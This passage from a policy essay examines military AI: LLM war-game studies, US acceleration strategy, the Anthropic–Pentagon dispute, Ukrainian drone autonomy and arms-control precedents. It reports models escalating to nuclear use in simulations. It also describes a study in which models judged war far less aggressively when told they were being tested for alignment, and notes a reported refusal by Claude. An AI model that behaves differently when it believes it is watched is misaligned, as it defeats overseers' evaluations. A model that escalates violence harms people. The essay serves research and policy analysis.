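With language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), researchers can run such games hundreds of times. In the study that began much of this work, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put models in charge of eight invented countries, where they could take actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally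 chose extreme violence. Some of the countries also entered arms races. Those models are long out of date, but a 2025 study of twelve newer ones had similar results.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models play the leaders of two nuclear powers across 21 crisis games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in most of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

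Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. He also built in random accidents that replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one. Only that side could tell it was an accident. In two games GPT-5.2 chose an extreme step short of all-out nuclear war, and an accident turned that step into all-out nuclear war.

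GPT-5.2 looks far more restrained in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put 151 scenarios to eight models in many variations and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, though threats were much more common. GPT-5.2 had used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of all its games in Payne's study.

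Part of the gap exists because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in each game. But even a 2 per cent chance on each of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, adds up to only 28 per cent. The rest probably comes from the set-up, in which each model faced an opponent that was also escalating and every game ended with a winner. In the Cuban crisis, by contrast, both sides made concessions. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

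Small changes to a question can also change a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

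The newest study in this line raises a doubt about all such tests. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. He set the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost to either low or high, giving 32 combinations. Every model rated each combination ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

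The extra sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian deaths mattered most for 12 once it was added, mainly because the chance of success had less influence. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But a model asked about war in an obvious safety test could give an army much less aggressive advice than it would later give the army's officers.

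These simulations are weak evidence of how a real command would behave. Real leaders have staff, allies, other sources of information and something to lose. Jensen and colleagues note that a military system would also come with its own instructions, documents and tools, which could make it behave quite differently from a bare model. They had no human answers to compare with the models', and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes systematic comparisons of models with people in realistic crises as scarce. In one of the few, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with American national-security experts in an imaginary crisis with China and found that the models could be more aggressive. These studies best support a modest concern, that a hurried officer may take advice from a system that would have answered differently if he had asked again.

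### How AI might calm a crisis

Better information can also give leaders more time to decide. Kennedy had a week to consider his response to the missiles in Cuba because a spy plane had photographed the sites before they were ready, and Moscow didn't yet know he had found them. Software that sorts satellite images in minutes could give a future president more time to think in a similar crisis, and software that compares several sensors might have shown that the five missiles reported to Petrov were sunlight. Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI could reduce wars that start from misperception. The security leaders interviewed by Pruet and colleagues saw benefits for intelligence as well as the danger of shorter decision times.

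Sensors can make a strike less or more likely, depending on what they find. A government has less reason to strike if it can see that its rival's army has stayed in barracks. But if it can see every one of its rival's missile submarines, it has a new opportunity to strike, and the rival has a new reason to strike first. The same satellites and software may track both armies and submarines, so a state can't easily get the reassurance without also creating the threat.

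Losing unmanned equipment may also provoke less anger than losing people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg, an American political scientist, found that security professionals in war games responded with less force after the enemy shot down a drone than after it shot down a crewed aircraft.

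But governments also send drones where they would not risk a pilot. Pruet and colleagues' interviewees feared that AI would make war politically easier and "riskless warfare" seem normal. Suppose that each lost aircraft has a 5 per cent chance of leading to war if it has a crew and a 1 per cent chance if it does not. Losing ten crewed aircraft would then create a 40 per cent chance of war. If commanders took more risks with drones and lost a hundred, the chance would be 63 per cent, even though each loss was only a fifth as likely to lead to war.

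## What governments under pressure are doing now

Models, war games and historical cases can show that rivalry might push a careful government into a dangerous programme. Governments' actions in 2026 are better evidence of whether this happens. The United States, Ukraine and China face very different dangers, but the same questions apply to all three: what threat the government names, what it has sped up, which safeguards it has loosened or kept, and whether it is security-seeking.

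### The American strategy

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted a strategy for military AI. In the memorandum that sets it out, Pete Hegseth tells senior officials and commanders that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment can mean anything from a model that invents facts to one that works against its user. Hegseth assumes both that falling behind is harmful (premise 3) and that speed means less care (premise 4).

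He refers to "adversaries" without naming a country and says that the United States already leads them, so the danger he describes is losing that lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more specific, describing one aim of the administration's AI policy as keeping technological dominance over China.

Hegseth ordered seven projects, including one to find new ways of fighting with AI, one to build AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and one to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each must report progress every month. He also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. That deadline depends on when American companies release models, not on what China or Russia does. In its public announcement, *Release of the War Department’s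 AI Acceleration Strategy*, the Pentagon also made it a goal to match the speed of the private AI sector.

The memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. It cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires before a major weapons programme goes into full production, but software updates and cheap drones often don't count as major programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth had already cut the staff of the office that oversees these tests by about half, citing efficiency.

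He asks officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", an assumption that can change whether testing is worth the delay. Suppose that a month's delay does an army 10 units of harm if it is fighting that month and none if it is not, and that skipping a month of testing does 2 units of harm through extra failures. An army at war should skip the testing, but one that faces a 1 per cent chance of war that month should test, because its expected harm from waiting is only 0.1 units. Testing remains the better choice until the chance of war reaches 20 per cent. Supporters of the strategy could answer that a visible lead also deters wars, which this example leaves out. The United States did fight a war with Iran in 2026, but few people would call Iran a rival in AI.

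The Navy Department, which also runs the Marine Corps, later adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy's main measure of success is "Mean Time to Effect", the time between new data arriving and a military response. A fleet could improve that figure while responding wrongly more often. The Navy also plans to run language models on ships that have lost contact with the shore, where nobody outside the crew could notice a fault.

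### What remains of the rules on human control

Since 2012 the main American safeguard on autonomous weapons has been a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that a January 2023 revision left the directive's core unchanged. Designers must ensure that people keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any autonomous weapon's use of force, a phrase quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

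President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June 2026, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. A week after the order, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new version shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to use their own judgement. The revision also has to deal with a basic disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon, which Tan (2026) discusses in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

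Trump's order favours speed, but it also requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* explains, and it keeps tests for security and reliability. While other officials look for requirements to waive, the Pentagon has introduced new rules on AI-written software, in effect since 8 September, which MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* sets out. Developers must treat such code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety.

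In April 2026, the US armed forces approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. It contains the passage that best fits the argument from competition. Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. According to the doctrine, faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. Robert Work raised a similar question in 2016, and the doctrine now contains a tentative answer. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future.

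### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January strategy also gave officials 180 days to start adding a new term to AI service contracts that allows the military to put a system to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up two limits on its model, Claude. It wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Romanian newspaper article *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in Adevărul, dates the refusal to February 2026. In March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. This barred it from defence contracts and threatened the business of other contractors that used its products.

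The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the law behind the second covers interference by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Washington court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

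Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. In Anthropic's favour, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the company had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery.

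Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the exclusion remains in force in the meantime. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

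Each side can present its position as a safety measure. Anthropic doesn't want its model to choose whom to kill, and the Pentagon doesn't want to depend in battle on a system whose maker may object to the mission. The dispute is partly about rivalry, because the Pentagon said it needed the most capable AI without guardrails to stay ahead of competitors. But it gave up a supplier whose model it had reportedly used to plan strikes on Iran. If it had cared only about speed, it would have kept Claude and accepted the two limits. Hegseth seems to have cared more about who decides how the military uses AI. Even so, The Decoder reports that OpenAI soon reached a deal for classified networks while citing similar red lines, which it protects through contract terms and technical safeguards rather than by refusing outright.

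### Whether a government that seeks dominance can be well-meaning

Hegseth's memorandum is headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". A state may seek dominance only because it thinks nothing less will keep it safe, rather than out of greed. Mearsheimer expects this of every great power. But a security-seeking state, by definition, would also accept mutual restraint if it could trust its rival, and Hegseth mentions no condition under which the United States would slow down, such as evidence that China had.

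Read literally, the memorandum describes a government that would rather be the only one building than have both sides hold back. Such a government is in a prisoner's dilemma, and better information about its rival would not change its choice. But this may read too much into the memorandum, because orders to subordinates are an odd place to offer restraint. The same administration later reached the understanding with China about human involvement that Lawder and Chiacu reported.

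A government's actions are better evidence of its aims than the headings in its documents. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while the administration was threatening military action over Greenland. Officials said such steps protected the United States, but these actions make it harder for other governments to believe that the country wants only safety.

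The argument also requires the government to believe that its programme is harmful. Hegseth accepts that rushing AI carries risks, but he considers the risks of delay greater and never says that everyone would be better off going slowly. His memorandum is strong evidence that a powerful government will openly put speed before safety and cite rivals as the reason, but it offers little evidence that this government would have preferred not to.

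### Ukraine

Ukrainian officials are already in the position that Hegseth asks his own officials to imagine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

Most Ukrainian attack drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link. Russian jammers break the link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, a jammer 100 metres from the drone reaches it with a signal 10,000 times stronger than that of an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away. Relays and better antennas help, but the pilot still tends to lose control in the last few hundred metres before the target.

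In May 2023 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, largely because of Russian electronic warfare. In October 2024 an official at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, told Reuters that most units were hitting their targets with only 30 to 50 per cent of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent. He thought AI could raise the rate to about 80 per cent. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported a similar gain in March 2025, from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

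An army uses nearly seven drones for each hit at a 15 per cent hit rate, and fewer than two at 75 per cent. These rates are estimates by people close to the programmes, not results of controlled trials, and they don't show how often a drone hit the wrong thing.

Drone makers have handed the work to software in stages:

| Stage | What the person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted flight | Steers the drone and picks the target | Keeps the drone steady |
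| Terminal guidance | Picks the target on a screen | Steers the last few hundred metres |
| Autonomous navigation | Sends the drone to an area and picks the target there | Finds the way without satellite signals |
| Target selection | Chooses the area and the kind of target | Finds and attacks a target of that kind |

Only the last row describes an autonomous weapon. Such a weapon becomes attractive when jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone before the drone arrives, because a program that recognises tanks can still pick a target when the pilot can't.

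Armies can counter jamming without letting drones select their own targets. Since 2024 Russia and Ukraine have both flown drones that unwind a thin glass fibre behind them. The fibre carries the pilot's signals, which jammers can't block. It adds weight, limits range and sometimes snags, but it keeps a person in control until impact. An army that adopts target selection because of jamming has therefore decided that the fibre's drawbacks are worse than the loss of human control, at least for some missions.

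Better drone cables do less to solve the shortage of soldiers. In April 2024 Ukraine lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 to find more troops. An army that needs a trained pilot for every drone has a strong reason to let one person run several. If ten drones reach their targets within the same minute, their operator has an average of six seconds to judge each target, and approval can become a formality. Kempkey and colleagues think the case for expecting AI to replace human decisions is strongest in long wars that leave a state short of people.

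Ukraine's limits on autonomy seem to have loosened early. In January 2023 Yaroslav Honchar, an officer who helped found a drone unit, told the Associated Press that Ukraine had "not crossed this line yet", stressing the "yet". That October the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had begun attacking without an operator on a small scale. This is a company's claim about its own product, and even guidance software was rare at the time. By Bondar's count, about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024 had AI. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) also reports an "Army of Robots" initiative by a former Ukrainian defence minister, whose plans are not necessarily the government's.

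Of the three governments, Ukraine's fits "security-seeking" best. It is defending its own territory, and LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, lists it among the states that supported or would accept an international protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2026. It apparently wants rules that would also bind Russia, and is building autonomous weapons while no such rules exist.

But Ukraine's case is a poor example of the security dilemma. Ukraine did not mistake a frightened neighbour for an aggressor, and reassuring Russia would not have removed the need for drones. The case does show that premises 3 and 4 can be so strong in wartime that a government willing to accept limits moves towards autonomy anyway. It is less clear that Ukrainian leaders think these drones harmful. Kempkey and colleagues call the risk that wars push states into deploying unsafe AI "plausible but highly conditional". The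 risk depends on how much performance an army gains by giving up safety and how strongly it prefers reliable weapons.

The pressure also spreads to countries that are not in the war. Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI by showing great powers what works. Drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, which also reports that Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) obtained an order to have the command working by 1 October 2027 and reports on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to the order, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

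### China

In its 2019 defence white paper, China's government accused the United States of provoking competition among the major countries. It also warned that China's military faced "risks from technology surprise and growing technological generation gap", a warning that an American official could have written about China.

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three overlapping phases, according to *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank. The first two are mechanisation and "informatisation". In the third, "intelligentisation", AI is supposed to speed up decisions and strikes. In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the state also makes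 it easier for universities and commercial companies to supply the armed forces.

Contracts are the best evidence that China is acting on this. Researchers at Georgetown University studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence institutes were central to the market, but a growing number of newer suppliers were entering it. The Decoder describes related work on thousands of procurement requests, which covered uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking, cyber defence, deepfake disinformation, and targeting on land, at sea and in space. Procurement records show what an army wants and what it has agreed to pay for, but not whether the systems work, what tests they passed or how much soldiers let them do on their own.

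China has stated narrow limits on military AI. In April 2018 its diplomats told a UN meeting that they supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Their definition covered only weapons that met several conditions, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by banning it. In November 2024 Xi Jinping also agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

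Sam Bresnick of Georgetown read 64 articles that Chinese defence experts published between 2016 and 2022, and found that many of the experts worried about poor data, weak testing and AI systems that commanders could not trust. It is unclear whether they influenced what the army bought.

Outsiders cannot check whether the Chinese military keeps to its stated limits, because it publishes neither its rules of engagement for AI nor its test results. Much of what outsiders know about American haste comes from a published memorandum, a senator's letter, a lawsuit and a document that reporters saw. China's system produces few such sources, so the absence of a known Chinese "Barrier Removal Board" does not show that China is more careful. Chinese planners can read Hegseth's memorandum, but American planners have to guess what China is doing and will probably assume the worst.

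Whether China is security-seeking depends largely on Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Chinese officials would call that defending what they already have, but most people in Taiwan would call it conquest. China might be security-seeking towards the United States but greedy towards Taiwan, and an American government that had promised to help Taiwan would find it hard to act on that difference.

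### What the documents show about motives

A strategy document is good evidence of what leaders ordered and which reasons they thought would persuade their subordinates, but weaker evidence of why they acted. The naval strategy that adopts Hegseth's view of imperfect alignment took more than a year to write, so work on it began before he signed his memorandum, and his language was apparently added to an existing plan. A spokesman for the Joint Staff likewise told Bloomberg that the new targeting doctrine came out of several years of exercises and war games, so its sentence about adversaries was probably not a sudden response to something China did.

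Hegseth gave a different reason for the new command in September. He said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", and pointed to cheap computing and cheap precision weapons. A government might want such a command even if no rival were ahead, because cheap drones would save it money. Contractors and the services can have similar motives. The targeting doctrine's sentence about adversaries is more useful because it is conditional: if adversaries advance, American forces may have to follow. To test the argument, someone could check in a few years whether the armed forces had tied each step towards autonomy to an assessment of what rivals could do.

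Issuing an order also doesn't ensure that officials will follow it. FPRI thinks the hardest problem for Hegseth's strategy is enforcement, because offices that lose by sharing data or by accepting each other's security approvals can quietly delay. Programme managers may also keep testing as before because they will take the blame for an accident. The number of requirements that the Barrier Removal Board has waived, and how many of those were for tests, would be a better guide to American safety than the memorandum is.

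### Whether caution was what slowed armies down

Some supporters of speed think the pressure is healthy. FPRI says the American military's usual weakness is getting inventions to the troops, which China does well. If so, the strategy's deadlines would correct a real fault. FPRI still recommends "safe speed", under which officials who waive a requirement would have to keep evaluating the system afterwards and track how long it takes to withdraw a faulty update.

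Scharre, whose doubts about an AI arms race appear earlier, also wants faster adoption. But in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, published in March 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, where he works, he calls it a fallacy that ethical worries and policies are the obstacle. He blames slow bureaucracies and purchasing, and a military culture resistant to change. He praises the strategy's focus on speed and adds that methods for making sure AI works will need to catch up.

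If Scharre is right, cutting safeguards gains little. Suppose a system takes 36 months to reach the troops, with 6 spent on testing and 30 on budgeting, contracts and approvals. Halving the testing would save 3 months, while halving the rest would save 15 and leave the tests intact. Premise 4 would then be false for much of the American effort, because the government could go much faster without accepting more risk. It would become true once the other delays were gone and testing was the main thing left to cut.

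Scharre uses the Patriot missile system to illustrate the danger of people losing control of an automated system. In 2003, its operators did not understand how it worked, partly because of its automation. After it shot down a second friendly aircraft, the American military effectively stopped using it for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. An army that fields a weapon before its operators understand it may therefore be unable to use it when it is needed.

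Abou-Elias and Hartung take a harsher view in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, arguing that the Pentagon now judges success by how quickly it adopts AI and not by whether the AI is reliable. Hegseth's text mostly supports them. He orders monthly figures on deployment speed and has officials rank projects "by speed and impact", but he asks for no figure on failures. However, he also wants to measure "mission impact", and an unreliable system should score badly on that if somebody measures it honestly.

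They also doubt that the technology will give the Pentagon the advantage it is taking these risks to gain. In the 1991 war against Iraq, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Government auditors later found that the coalition had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones for each target it destroyed. This supports scepticism about premise 3, although precision weapons have improved greatly since.

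### Whether haste has already done harm

The known failures of military automation mostly predate the current rush. Besides discussing the Patriot, Scharre compares two cyberattacks. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, spread to computers in 150 countries but did no collateral damage, because its designers had built in several safeguards. NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, had no such safeguards and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The comparison shows the value of safeguards, but it doesn't show that Russia left them out because it was in a hurry.

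In 2026, a strike on a school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon said it was investigating. This is the worst recent case that people might connect with AI, but Bloomberg's reporters did not link it to AI, and the reports that American forces used Claude to analyse targets in Iran do not connect Claude with this strike.

None of this evidence links a death or failed mission to an AI system that a government fielded too soon. That is only mildly reassuring, because the American policy is less than a year old and armies keep their accident reports secret, especially in wartime. Investigators could blame haste for the Osprey crash because they had a list of the tests that managers had skipped, and the crash was of the kind those tests were meant to study. To reach a similar finding about military AI, investigators would need a record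 of what its developers left untested, and a government that waives the tests may never create one.

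## Whether agreements or self-imposed limits can relieve the pressure

A government that waives tests because it fears a rival could keep them if the rival promised to keep its own and the government believed the promise. It could also keep them without a promise if it decided that testing would not weaken it in battle. According to premise 5, neither an agreement nor a self-imposed limit relieves the pressure in time.

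### What an agreement has to achieve

In an assurance game, where each government holds back if it expects its rival to, an agreement only has to raise confidence. Suppose a government needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival is holding back, but puts the chance at 60 per cent. The rival then admits inspectors who would catch a cheat half the time and would never accuse an honest state. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is honest rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75 per cent, and the government can hold back. Inspectors who would catch a cheat only 30 per cent of the time would still raise the chance to about 68 per cent, which is just enough.

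In a prisoner's dilemma, a government arms even if it is certain that its rival won't, so an agreement also has to leave a cheater worse off. In a ten-year agreement, for example, mutual restraint might be worth 4 a year to each side, undetected cheating 5 and mutual arming 2. A state that keeps its word gets 40. A state that cheats from the start, and whose rival finds out after *t* years and arms as well, gets 5*t* + 2(10 − *t*), or 20 + 3*t*. It therefore gains from cheating only if it keeps the secret for more than six years and eight months. The rival imposes the penalty itself by arming, so the agreement needs no court.

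But if the first year of cheating is worth 30, because it yields access to the rival's networks that the rival can't easily remove, the cheating state gets 48 even if the rival finds out after a year. Cyber agents are particularly hard to limit because detection deters states from seeking advantages that build up slowly but does little to deter them from seeking sudden ones.

### What a rival could check

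| What the agreement limits | How a rival could check | How a cheat could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Ships, aircraft and large launchers | Satellites and visits to bases | With difficulty, if the numbers are large |
| Small drones | Visits to factories, trade in parts | Make them alongside civilian drones |
| Training of the most advanced models | Satellite images of data centres, power use, chip sales | Spread the work over smaller sites |
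| Field tests of swarms | Satellites, shared flight data | Test in simulation |
| Targeting software and its updates | Running the software, with the owner's help | Load another version afterwards |
| The setting that lets a weapon fire without approval | No reliable way from outside | Change it in seconds |

Monitoring data centres would do little to help limit drones, because a program that recognises tanks runs on a small chip and takes relatively little computing power to train.

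A satellite can photograph a drone swarm being tested over a desert range, but the picture doesn't show whether anyone was approving the swarm's targets. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar difficulty with missiles, and in the START treaty of 1991 they agreed to broadcast most of their flight-test data without encryption and to exchange recordings. Drone-building states could share the commands that passed between operator and swarm during a test, though this would prove only that the operator was in control during that test.

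The START treaty also protected design secrets by having inspectors count the warheads on a missile while a cover hid their shape. Nobody has found an equivalent cover for targeting software, because inspectors would need to know what the software does, which is what its owner wants to hide.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial way round this in 2013. An army would record every attack, including the operator's order, and give an international body only a short digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the record, but changing a single character of the record changes the fingerprint. If somebody later claimed that a machine had chosen a target by itself, the army could hand over the record of that attack alone, and inspectors could check it against the fingerprint.

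The scheme would detect an army rewriting its records after an embarrassing strike, but not one that falsified them from the beginning. It also would not show whether an operator who approved ten targets a minute had looked at any of them, and an army at war might refuse to hand over its records. The scheme is therefore good enough for the assurance game, where modest evidence can be enough to secure cooperation, but probably not for a prisoner's dilemma in which one side is determined to cheat.

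### Blinding lasers, 1995

In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already offering a portable one for sale, and the American army had a rifle-mounted laser close to production. The Pentagon had opposed a ban, but it changed its policy that September and cancelled the army's laser the following month. More than 100 states have since joined the ban. It has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used such lasers on any scale.

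The ban on blinding laser weapons was possible largely because armies gave up so little. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him, and any country that fielded the weapon could expect its own troops to be blinded in return. The drafters also let armies keep laser rangefinders and the beams that guide bombs, even though these can damage eyes by accident.

Governments banned blinding laser weapons without restricting the lasers that surgeons, surveyors and supermarkets use. This counts against the claim, made by sceptics of AI arms control, that no treaty can limit a technology with so many peaceful uses. The precedent is weaker for autonomous weapons, because a blinding laser is a distinct piece of equipment, whereas a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in software.

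Some campaigners want a narrow ban like the one on blinding lasers. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Such a rule could still allow air-defence autopilots. But drones cause most Russian casualties in Ukraine, so an army that gave up autonomous attacks on soldiers might lose far more than armies did by giving up blinding lasers.

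### Missile defences, 1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited a weapon that both superpowers had already begun to build. In 1967 Robert McNamara told Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that missile defences would only drive each side to build more missiles. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. Soviet leaders later changed their minds, and in May 1972 the two countries agreed to limit themselves to 200 interceptors each, at two sites. Two years later they cut this to 100 at one site. The Americans finished their site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months.

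The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by signing the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. Cheating was also slow and easy to detect, since a nationwide defence needed enormous radars that took years to build, and the treaty forbade each side to interfere with the satellites used to look for them. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. The radar never went into operation, and the United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute.

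The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a response to the American withdrawal.

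The treaty did not limit warheads, and both sides kept competing by putting many more of them on their missiles while it was in force. A cap on the number of military drones might similarly shift spending to the software inside them, which is harder to monitor and arguably more dangerous. The closest modern equivalent of the Krasnoyarsk radar is a very large data centre. If the most dangerous cyber agents continue to need such sites, a treaty could give years of warning, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power.

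Governments banned blinding lasers before any large army depended on them, but the Soviet Union already had interceptors around Moscow when it agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. An agreement can therefore still come after deployment has begun, though both of these covered weapons that promised little at the time.

### Geneva, November 2026

The laser ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and incendiary weapons. The treaty's members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. Before the conference, a group of government experts had reached consensus on what rules for autonomous weapons might contain, but had not decided whether they should be binding.

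Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, Khaama Press reports, citing Reuters. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel was enough to block the proposal. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to the conference's president, Julien Thöni, and the members settled on "develop" (Swiss broadcaster RTS, carried by Yeni Safak in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

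The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. According to Anews, the committee wants binding rules against autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people.

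Nakamitsu is right that a treaty is still possible, but the process is slow. The laser ban took nearly three years to come into force after governments adopted it. If they adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2028 and it takes as long, it will not bind any government until about 2031. That is more than three years after the American Autonomous Warfare Command is due to be operating.

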